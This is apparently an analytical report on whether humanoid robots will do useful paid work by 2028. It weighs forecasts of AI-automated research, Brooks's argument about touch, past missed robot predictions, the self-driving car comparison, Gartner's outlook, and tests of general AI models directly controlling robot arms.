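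Tesla has made clear progress, with weekly output growing about tenfold between the spring and August of 2026. But there is still reason to discount its target dates, because Musk's date for supplying robots to other companies moved back by at least a year between July 2024 and December 2026. If it moves back another year, the first outside customers will receive their robots at the end of 2028.

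### AI that replaces researchers

The fourth premise differs from the others in predicting that the rate of progress itself will change. Its most specific dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human research team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

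Three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast for the first of these had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then extended recent trends in various ways and got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

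The evidence is weaker than those precise dates suggest. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 in Anthropic's overall pace. Even with its most aggressive settings, METR's own model had given a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 a less than 4% chance. The model therefore underestimated recent progress, and METR had not settled on an explanation when it published.

Both forecasts are about work done on a computer. An AI that could automate all white-collar work could design a robot hand, but somebody would still have to build it and test whether it lasts.

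The group's best-known statement about the physical economy is in an older work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI improves its own research until it reaches superintelligence. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, puts superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy at about 2029. So even in a scenario that many readers thought extreme, robots take over most physical work about a year after superintelligence. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. If every later step also came five months early, most of the economy would be automated in late 2028 or during 2029.

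In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that sceptics expect two kinds of bottleneck to stretch AI-driven change over decades. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, would slow the improvement of AI. Others, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories, would slow its effect on the economy. In the AI 2027 scenario, very capable AI would address the second kind by converting existing factories to make robots, much as American carmakers switched to aircraft in the Second World War. That would require governments to treat robots as urgently as they treated bombers, and a robot design that is ready to copy.

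### What automated research could speed up

Some of the work of developing a robot can be done entirely on computers, and some needs a physical machine. AI has already done parts of the computer work, and researchers have measured the results in four areas. Most of the experiments below used GPT-4 or other models of its time, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the results probably understate what the newer models can do.

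**Simulations.** Before a policy can practise in simulation, somebody has to create the virtual objects, the task and a test of success. In *GenSim* (2023), Wang, Ling and colleagues used GPT-4 to write these as code, expanding a set of tabletop tasks about tenfold, to more than 100. Policies trained on the generated tasks then did 25% better than the baselines on new tasks with a real robot arm. AI can therefore supply more variety with little human effort. But a simulated finger will slip on a bag of crisps as a real one would only if the underlying physics is accurate, and improving the physics requires measurements from real objects.

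**Reward functions.** In simulated practice, a piece of code called a reward function scores each attempt. Writing a good one is difficult. A robot that earns points for moving its hand towards a cup may learn to hover beside it rather than grasp it. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write several candidate functions, trained a policy with each, and had GPT-4 use the results to write better ones. The resulting functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In *DrEureka*, a follow-up a year later, a language model also chose how to vary the conditions in the simulation, and a real four-legged robot learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

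A language model can also write the program that moves the robot. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of doing this on 17 tasks for a simulated robot dog and a simulated arm with a hand. When the model wrote code that called on a fixed library of movements, it completed half of the tasks. When it wrote a reward function and a conventional program calculated the movements, it completed 90%. So the model was more useful for specifying what the robot should achieve than for choosing among ready-made movements.

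**Mechanical design.** *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews et al., 2023) describes a program that started with a shapeless block in simulation and changed its form until it could walk. This took 26 seconds on an ordinary computer. The researchers then cast the design in silicone rubber and confirmed that it walked. The program was not a language model, and the small rubber robot was far simpler than Optimus, which has about 10,000 parts, most of them new. For a humanoid hand, the nearest equivalent would be an AI that tries thousands of tendon and gear layouts in simulation and passes the best few to a workshop.

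How much AI speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the work happens on computers. Suppose that a new robot hand takes two years to develop, with one year of design, coding and simulation and one year of making and testing parts. If AI does the first year's work ten times as fast, the project takes just over 13 months, which is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below 12 months. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

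Supporters of the fourth premise can reply that the physical share of the project is not fixed. Better simulation replaces some physical tests, and a better researcher gets more information from each test that remains. If AI cut the number of prototypes from ten to three, the physical half of the project would shrink as well. Nobody has yet measured how much physical testing AI can save in developing robot hands.

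### Wear, rare faults and parallel testing

The main objection to the fourth premise is that some faults appear only after long physical use. Gears wear, cables fray, seals let in dust and soft fingertips tear. On this view, no AI, however intelligent, can know that a hand will last a year until hands have run for about a year.

The usual reply is that a company can test many robots at once. Tesla's planned academy would allow this on a scale no robot maker has had before. How much this helps depends on the type of fault.

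A large fleet works well for finding rare faults that can occur at any time, such as a software error when two events coincide. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, a single robot running 20 hours a day would need about 500 days to show it once. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would show it about once an hour while running, or about 100 times in five days. That would be enough for engineers to find the cause and then check that a correction works.

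Parallel testing helps much less with wear. If a typical gear wears out after 4,000 hours, a robot running 20 hours a day will take 200 days to wear one out, however many other robots are running. Ten thousand robots that run for 100 hours each build up a million hours in total, but each gear has had only 100 hours of wear. Lifetimes vary from gear to gear, so a larger fleet will include weaker gears that fail earlier, and engineers can learn from those.

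Engineers can shorten durability tests by running a part hotter, faster or under heavier loads than in normal use, or by measuring wear after a few hundred hours and projecting it forward. AI could improve both methods by fitting better models of how materials degrade. But both can mislead. For example, a gear that would wear smooth in normal use may crack under double the load, so the test would not show how it will fail for customers.

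Each redesign must also be tested from the start. If a hand must survive two months of continuous use, and engineers need one month to redesign it and make new parts, Tesla could complete about four rounds between December 2026 and the end of 2027. If the hand must last six months, Tesla could complete one round and most of a second. Engineers can learn more from each round by testing several designs at once, which is where a large fleet and an AI that proposes good alternatives would help most.

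An academy also differs from the places where customers will use the robots. Ten thousand robots that practise in similar rooms can all miss the same problem, such as flour dust in a bakery or a dog in a hallway. The makers could spread supervised test robots across many workplaces, but this would require more staff and add risk.

If AI replaces the best researchers in mid-2027, it will have about 18 months until the end of 2028. That is enough time for many rounds of work on software and rare faults, but perhaps only two to four generations of a hand that has to last several months. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for the robot's AI than for its hands and gears.

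### The industrial explosion

A more ambitious version of the argument is that AI will eventually speed up physical production as well. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how this could happen. People currently build the machines that build robots. Once robots and AI can do all of that work, including mining, construction and repair, they can build more robots, which build still more. Growth then no longer depends on the number of human workers.

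The speed of this loop depends on how long robots take to double their number, including the time to produce the factories and materials they need. If doubling takes a year, going from 1,000 robots to a million takes about ten years, because that is ten doublings. If doubling takes two months, the same growth takes 20 months.

The loop also has to be nearly complete. If people still do a tenth of the work that each new robot requires, the same workforce can support at most ten times the output. Growth then stops unless more people join or robots take over the remaining tasks. The last few tasks, which are likely to need the most skilful hands, therefore determine when the explosion can start. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that even if robots suddenly became much more capable, production would need time to catch up.

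Forethought expects AI to start by directing human labour, telling people what to do, following the work of many of them in real time and adjusting the plan as they go. This needs only advances in thinking, so it will probably happen before fully autonomous robot factories, and demand for robots will grow once human workers have reached their limits. AI-directed workers could build robot factories and test equipment faster than companies do today, which would help humanoids reach scale by 2028. But if strong AI makes manual workers much more productive, employers will have less reason to buy a humanoid that is slower than those workers.

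The argument is also not specific to humanoids. An AI that designs a factory from scratch could choose robots with wheels or longer arms, or machines fixed to the floor, so the number of robots might increase enormously with few humanoids among them.

Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI debate the end point of this process in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra calls it "self-sufficient AI", meaning a system of AI, factories, mines, chip plants and robots that needs no physical or mental work from people. She thinks it is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experienced workers have never written down. But self-sufficiency is a far stricter test than usefulness. A humanoid that stocks shelves all night and needs a technician once a week would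 not meet Cotra's definition, but it could still be worth buying. Makers could therefore sell useful robots in 2028 even if Lee is right about self-sufficient AI.

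## The case that broad usefulness is many years away

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks forecast that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that current training methods cannot teach a machine to use its hands. The research company Gartner (2026) expects humanoids to be in regular use by 2028, but at fewer than 20 companies in manufacturing and supply chains. Both forecasts could prove right, because a robot can move boxes without much dexterity. Gartner expects other designs, often on wheels, to do the available work better, and that could remain true even if AI made humanoids dexterous next year.

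### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks has built robots for decades. His companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the humanoid makers on the other side.

He starts from the makers' own sales argument, which is that a humanoid will be able to do existing jobs without any change to the workplace. To do that, it needs hands about as good as a person's. Many buyers don't need hands that good. A pharmacy that wants boxes taken off a shelf doesn't need a robot that can also tie a shoelace. His argument therefore applies mainly to the claim that humanoids will do many different jobs, and less to whether some will be worth buying.

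His central premise is that human dexterity depends on touch. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails to pick up a match from the table and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to pressure, and others detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

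The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster, but weaker evidence that the task is impossible without touch, because the woman did light the match. However, she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand and her muscles, and she had learned the skill with working fingertips. One reader of the essay objected that a machine could learn the same task from other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he had no objection to other sensors, only to the plan to rely on ordinary colour cameras. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and gave the example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket and finding the right object without looking.

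Because deep learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, robot companies hope that enough data will do the same for robot hands. Brooks argues that all three successes relied on engineers who already knew how to capture and prepare the signal.

Speech recognisers, for example, usually learn from processed sound rather than raw microphone output. Software samples the sound perhaps 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of the sound a listener needed so they could fit more calls on a wire. Image-recognition software keeps neighbouring pixels together and applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it can recognise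 a cat anywhere in it. That design imitates cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as word pieces, about 50,000 different ones for English, and convert each into a long list of numbers that reflects how it resembles the others.

People have never had a way to record, store, send and replay touch, so engineers don't know which parts of a touch signal a learning system needs.

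The three examples do not support this conclusion equally well. By Brooks's own account, language models learn their word pieces and the matching numbers from data, while engineers choose the general scheme. A network might learn a good encoding of touch in the same way, once hands have sensors that produce enough data. Telephone engineers could also test whether a compressed signal kept enough information by checking whether a listener understood it. Teleoperation offers a similar test for hands. If an operator who sees only camera images can make a robot do a task, those images contain enough information for that task, and a policy could in principle learn it without touch. An operator can fold a towel this way, but probably can't find keys at the bottom of a bag.

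Brooks concludes from this that robots will not become dexterous by watching people. In 2025 Figure announced that it would train robots on everyday video filmed from a person's viewpoint. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up. Teleoperation records the robot's own movements, but Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, then his colleague, on four weaknesses. Operators get no sense of force at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, feel nothing through its skin, and achieve a precision of only one to three centimetres. Robots can fold towels and T-shirts despite all four, which may be why folding clothes was among the first jobs that companies gave to humanoids.

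### Results since the essay

Brooks made his strongest claim when a reader asked whether slow robots might still be useful. He answered that current approaches would not be able to learn the tasks at all, so speed was not the issue. Within four months, Physical Intelligence's robot had done ten of the 15 tasks in Holson's Humanoid Olympics, a list Brooks had cited as an example of what humanoids must be able to do. The company's engineers guided the robot through each task repeatedly. Understanding AI reports that they used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach it to turn a sock inside out. A success rate of 52% is far too low for paid work, but it shows that the robot had learned something.

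Newer models need less teaching. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced one that could do a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI then said its S1 model could do new tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. These are the companies' own claims, and Skild's video shows an already trained model what to do, which is different from teaching a model to handle objects from video alone.

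General-purpose models are harder to reconcile with Brooks's argument, because they take in text and images and were not built specifically for robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, cites two 2026 papers in which OpenAI's Astra beat leading VLAs at manipulation. However, sight may be enough for tasks that mostly require moving a gripper to the right place.

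Figure has moved towards Brooks's position by giving Helix 02 touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. If that approach produces a dexterous robot within a few years, Brooks will have been right about touch but too pessimistic about the timing. Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also thinks data alone will not be enough. He expects step-by-step progress from robots that can feel, control their force and learn by doing, with no "ChatGPT moment".

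Other prominent researchers doubt the data-driven approach altogether. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the faith in more training data fundamentally flawed, although his company makes humanoids. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. The same article also describes contrary evidence from Physical Intelligence, whose π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on, apparently by combining skills it had learned separately.

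Brooks also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right thing. He points out that policies react only to the robot's current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan with their hands and adjust it by touch. The planners in current systems run too slowly to guide individual fingers.

Brooks's figure of ten years comes from a rule of thumb. In 2024, he wrote that he had rarely seen a new technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. In September 2025, he judged that no laboratory had come close to demonstrating real dexterity. By his rule, the ten years had not started, so the first profitable deployment would come after September 2035.

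The rule already looks too slow for software. The Mercedes-Benz trial came only three years after the first VLA, although Brooks could fairly reply that picking brackets requires little dexterity. Galbot's pharmacy robots are closer to a counterexample because they work in nearly 100 stores, but that doesn't show they are profitable. "Minimal dexterity" is also so vague that Brooks and his critics could disagree about whether the same robot has it.

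### New objects and longer jobs

Even if the problem of touch were solved, a robot that does one task well would still be far from a general worker. Understanding AI argues that conventional automation has already taken over most of the tasks worth months of training. Much of the remaining work is too varied to justify retraining a robot for every change.

Progress in getting robots to cope with unfamiliar conditions has been quick but uneven. In March 2026, Generalist showed a pair of robot arms putting a phone into its box and taking it out again. The company said it had prepared the demonstration in a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Roboticists were impressed because a change of lighting had been enough to make many earlier demonstrations fail. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, said that coping with a new background was basically solved, at least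 for his company. He said it was still hard, for example, for a robot that had learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip to do the same with a backpack that had buckles.

Real jobs also last longer than demonstrations. Holson's second list includes two tasks he calls "long horizon", taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, and neither takes more than five minutes. Rebuilding an engine takes hours, and the robot has to remember what it has already done. Its sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, so developers have to compress the record. Physical Intelligence's most recent model, as of early September 2026, stored past observations as text and had a memory of 15 minutes.

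Errors accumulate too. If a job has 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish without a mistake in about 8% of attempts (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). To finish 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time, or notice and correct its own mistakes.

Theophile Gervet, the president of the startup Genesis AI, isn't worried about long jobs. He thinks robotics companies should supply skills that last five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general-purpose AI companies. Those companies' models already plan well, as the obstacle-route test with GPT-6 Astra suggests. But planning and handling are hard to separate because, halfway through a job, people often discover something that changes the plan. A mechanic who feels a bolt starting to strip will change tools before it breaks, but a planner that receives only images may not detect the problem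 in time.

### Robot forecasts since 1983

Sceptics can also point to a long record of missed dates. In a chart headed "Robotics is always about a decade away", Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected past forecasts for home robots and general-purpose robots, and showed for each one when the forecaster made it and what arrival date it gave. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told Time magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 South Korea's minister of information and communication predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Moravec's prediction of bathroom-cleaning robots by 2010 fits the same pattern.

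Confident public predictions about robots have tended to be too early. Bold predictions are more likely to attract attention and be remembered, so the record does not show how often forecasters in general were wrong. Some of the predictions on the chart are not yet due. According to *Media Monitor*, Jensen Huang claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would reach human-level ability that year, but no result published by early December comes close.

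Optimists reply that the technology has changed, so old failures have little bearing on it. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, says that humanoids at RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, began to fall over less about two years ago. Teams no longer needed people to follow the robots around. Biswas credits better hardware, better algorithms and walking controllers trained in simulation. The 2026 competition had 55 humanoid teams, and from 2028 its football leagues will be for humanoids only. Despite their own chart, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also conclude that the robots "are indeed coming", though they add that this does not guarantee a humanoid in every kitchen tomorrow.

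This is a good reply to anyone who treats the missed dates as proof that robots will be late again, but earlier forecasters also had new technology to point to. Moravec based his forecast on faster computers, which arrived without the robots he expected. Biswas, who has seen the recent progress firsthand, still says that functioning humanoids do not exist today.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

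The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote in 2026 that robot learning for manipulation feels like self-driving cars did in 2015, when dozens of startups were entering the field with impressive demonstrations. Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving project, said that year that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, didn't get one. Ford promised in 2016 to mass-produce cars with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and private car ownership to become largely obsolete by 2025.

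Google's project became Waymo, which had robotaxis in 11 cities by about the start of September 2026. Waymo began serving people from an interest list in Houston in February, and by late September anyone there could hail a car (Waymo, 2026). By 21 October it had also opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported in July that the company was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year and planned to start in London. But nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car, and most places have no robotaxis.

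The forecasters of 2015 and 2016 were right that self-driving cars would work but wrong about how soon they would spread. Understanding AI notes that Waymo's cars now crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but it took about a decade to get from convincing demonstrations to a service in a limited number of cities. If humanoids took as long, starting from where they were in 2025, they would reach a similar stage around 2035.

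The comparison with self-driving cars fits some jobs better than others. Developers needed very high reliability before they could remove the driver, because a driving error can kill somebody. When a humanoid drops a bracket, its owner usually loses only a little time. A factory can also choose the task and keep people away from the robot. Humanoids should therefore be able to start narrow jobs sooner than cars could start driving alone. For general work, the comparison may understate the difficulty. Driving is one activity on roads with shared rules and markings, while a household robot would need hundreds of skills in homes with no common layout. It would also meet many more of the unusual situations that delayed self-driving cars.

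Brooks instead emphasizes that the meaning of "self-driving" changed. In 2018 it meant that a car needed no human control after receiving its destination. By 2025 it meant that nobody sat in the driver's seat, while people elsewhere monitored the cars and occasionally sent instructions. Humanoids could also enter service with remote human help. A robot that regularly needs help from a remote operator might be a good product, but it would not meet the milestone of doing paid work without one.

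### The vote in Hangzhou

On 22 October 2025, a large robotics conference in Hangzhou, China, held a debate on the question "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers: True or False?" The wording comes from the programme in Robohub's *What's coming up at #IROS2025?* (2025). About 3,000 people attended, and 80% of them voted no before the debate and 90% afterwards, according to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*.

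The official question gave no date, but Nautilus describes it as asking whether humanoids would replace most workers by 2050. The difference matters because "soon" might mean five years, while 2050 was 25 years away. The vote is therefore reliable evidence only of doubt about the near future. It is also weak evidence about whether humanoids will be useful by 2028, since someone who expects a million of them to be sorting parts by then could still have voted no.

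The voters knew more about robots than the public does, but many may have been early in their careers. Han, Guo and Wang (2026), in *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration*, report that 55.77% of the conference's 8,004 registered participants were students. Ken Goldberg, who moderated the debate, attributes the shift from 80% to 90% largely to an argument by Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics. She pointed out that cars, computers and mobile phones had not permanently raised unemployment in the United States. Her argument was about employment, so the shift is not evidence about what robots can do.

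When Nautilus asked whether the audience might share a blind spot, Goldberg said no, because these people work with robots and know their limits. He said humanoids still couldn't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. But knowing a technology's faults doesn't always help people foresee a breakthrough. Brooks admits that the success of deep learning astonished most researchers, including him.

### Gartner's forecast for factories and warehouses

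Many people who expect humanoids to find real work by 2028 expect that work to be narrow. On 21 January 2026, Gartner forecast that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond experiments, and fewer than 20 would use them in live production for manufacturing or supply chains. It expected most of those robots to stay in tightly controlled environments rather than busy, changing warehouses.

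Gartner's forecast is about the number of companies, so it could be right even if there are many robots. Nineteen companies using 5,000 humanoids each would have 95,000. The limit of 20 companies could also prove too low. By the end of 2026, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens, Xiaomi, Longcheer, Joyson and CATL had used or tested humanoids in factories. Several were only running trials, but if all seven moved to regular production, 13 more companies doing the same would prove Gartner wrong. Whether the forecast is right will depend partly on whether Gartner counts wheeled humanoids such as BMW's AEON.

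The German parts supplier Schaeffler has plans closer to Gartner's forecast. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) reports that the British company Humanoid intends to install 1,000 to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler's factories by 2032. The first are due between late 2026 and mid-2027, and one of their first jobs will be handling boxes. Even 2,000 robots would average only about 350 a year.

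Industry bodies are more hopeful about humanoids in factories than in homes. Koetsier's *Humanoids and manufacturing* reports that Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, expects humanoids to become common in factories and warehouses within a decade, but probably not in homes any time soon. The International Federation of Robotics also thinks that mass adoption as household helpers may not happen in the near or medium term (*Humanoid Robots*).

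### Wheels and fixed arms

Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids by about 2040, but he thinks they will look different from both people and today's machines. He predicts that they will have wheels instead of feet and one, two or three arms, and that many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups in place of hands. He expects some to have cameras in their hands or sensors that detect light outside the visible range. If he is right, a forecast of "millions of humanoids" could come true largely through machines that few people today would call humanoid.

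One argument against legs is that they make a robot harder to control. In Biswas's example of moving a block from one place to another, a wheeled robot's software can mostly plan positions because the base is stable. Software for a legged humanoid must also plan forces, velocities and accelerations, which is much harder. He told AIhub that humanoids are rarely the right solution for an application today. Wheeled robots also stay upright without power and cost less to develop and make, but they can't climb stairs or cross rough ground.

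Some jobs don't require the robot to move around. A reader of Understanding AI argued in a comment that an arm bolted to the floor takes up less space, is simpler to build and repair, can learn from less data, and can draw power from the building and connect directly to servers.

Fixed robot arms can use the same advances in AI as humanoids, and often get them first. According to *Media Monitor*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ran on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot without legs. Generalist's phone demonstration also used two arms. Better AI control therefore makes both fixed arms and humanoids more useful, but the owner of an arm doesn't have to wait for engineers to solve walking, balance and falls. That weakens the case for buying humanoids, even if AI improves as fast as their makers hope.

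Gartner favours "polyfunctional" robots, which can do several jobs without copying the human body. TechChannel News' *Humanoid robots to stall at pilot scale* reports Gartner's view that these designs, often with wheels and unusually placed sensors, perform better and are more adaptable. In June, Gartner (2026) included them among its eight top trends in supply-chain technology. In the AIhub discussion, Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, suggests that several robots of different shapes, working together, might handle as wide a range of tasks as a person without any one of them being general-purpose.

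RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) concedes that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs and that a fixed arm is better at welding car frames. But it argues that humanoids will have the advantage for roughly the next decade because they fit into a world built for people. Lemaignan et al. (2026) list a similar argument among the common justifications for humanoids, along with the claim that humanoids are general-purpose in a way that other robots are not. Biswas replies that these arguments assume the humanoid works.

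The advantage of legs also varies by place. Most factories and warehouses have flat floors, where legs add little. Stairs and clutter are more common in homes, but Burnstein and the International Federation of Robotics expect adoption there to be slow. Up to 2028, then, the most likely buyers are factories and warehouses, which have the least need for legs.

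## Can general AI models control a robot?

Since September 2026, general-purpose AI models have controlled robot arms by choosing each gripper position, with no specialised policy in between. They often succeed at picking up rigid objects and putting them down. They usually fail when they have to control separate fingers without examples to copy, and they are too slow and expensive for almost any paid job. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether progress in digital AI carries over to physical skill. If it does, robots could start to improve as quickly as coding agents have. But the evidence covers only three months, and the best model has changed several times.

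### From choosing steps to choosing positions

In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model split a request into steps for a robot. To clean up a spill, the robot would first "obtain a rag" and then "navigate to the spill". Williams explains that the model's general knowledge helped it choose sensible steps, for example by ruling out a placemat as a rag. Other software still had to turn "pick up a rag" into arm movements, which proved harder than choosing the steps.

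Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), addressed that problem in July 2023 by producing the movements itself. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares it to GPT-3, the 2020 language model whose size let it do many tasks without training for each one. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unseen scenarios, according to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026). Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and needed four AI chips outside the robot. Most developers then built their own VLAs.

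VLAs can still do badly on tasks they have not trained for. *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot. After further training on the researchers' other tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 6.2% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 23.8% when the researchers' system also gave it relevant snippets of human demonstrations as it worked.

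General-purpose models had also been improving, from a low level. When Anthropic tested its own models on humanoid and four-legged robots, the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a good run, a chat model could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. None of the models could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted its skill at using computers and making 3D models, such as one of a car's transmission. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in early tests, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20. The puzzle task requires more precision,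 since the block can be a centimetre or two off and still land in the bowl.

### One control cycle

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, describe a system that lets Astra control one or two arms. To put a block in a bowl, it works as follows:

1. The system sends Astra the latest camera images and the measured position of each gripper. It can add depth maps or touch readings.
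2. Astra works out where the block is relative to the gripper and chooses the next short movement.
3. It writes that movement as numbers. For each arm, it gives a distance in three directions, a rotation, a gripper setting between 0 and 1, and a limit on the number of control steps.
4. Conventional software adds the distance to the gripper's current position to get a target. It checks that the joints can reach the target and moves the arm there in small increments.
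5. Astra receives new images and the remaining gap between the target and the gripper's actual position, and then chooses the next movement.

Suppose the gripper is 30 cm above the table and Astra commands it to move down 12 cm, to a height of 18 cm. If the gripper stops at 19 cm, the feedback to Astra shows that it is 1 cm short, and Astra can try again or check the image for something in the way. The software rejects movements that the joints can't make, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision, so Astra has to plan a safe path.

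RT-2 worked in a similar cycle, but it had learned from robot demonstrations which numbers to output. Astra instead reasons about the scene before each movement, which makes it more flexible but much slower.

A general-purpose model can instead write a program in advance to run the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared this method with direct control by the model, using a real two-armed robot and 20 fixed scenes. The robot had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of the scenes when it controlled the robot directly, while its program succeeded in 30%. The program failed almost every time on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps, because its code had to anticipate every case. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of scenes in an easier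 test. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells AI training data. The test was small, but the gap between direct control and the program is unlikely to be chance.

Direct control depends heavily on feedback. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes experiments on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tests, in which researchers removed one source of information at a time. Without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average task took 35.6 decisions instead of 16.7, and 58.3 minutes instead of 32.5. Without a record of its earlier actions, Astra put a block in a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

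In the same tests, the robot had to lift a pot with both hands. The model recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly, and it succeeded once the researchers told it to hold the handles. It could already make the movement and lacked only the knowledge of where to grip. An instruction like this is much less likely to help when the difficulty is in controlling the fingers. Astra still could not pick up a bowl after the researchers gave it extra information about the shape of a robot hand's fingers and palm.

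### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Most of these tests use arms fixed to a table. In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics v0.1, in which general-purpose models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. A month later, the firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presented AA-Robotics-Sim, which gives each model control of a Unitree G1, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

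The ten tasks resemble housework and light industrial work. The robot plays a melody on a toy piano, makes a checkmating move in chess, adds numbers on an abacus, carries a box to a shelf, puts a dish in a dishwasher, loads a washing machine, fits a part onto a cart on a conveyor, pours water through a coffee dripper, waters plants and walks to a goal without disturbing packages. Each model first gets five practice attempts at a task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

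GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With credit for partial progress, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7.

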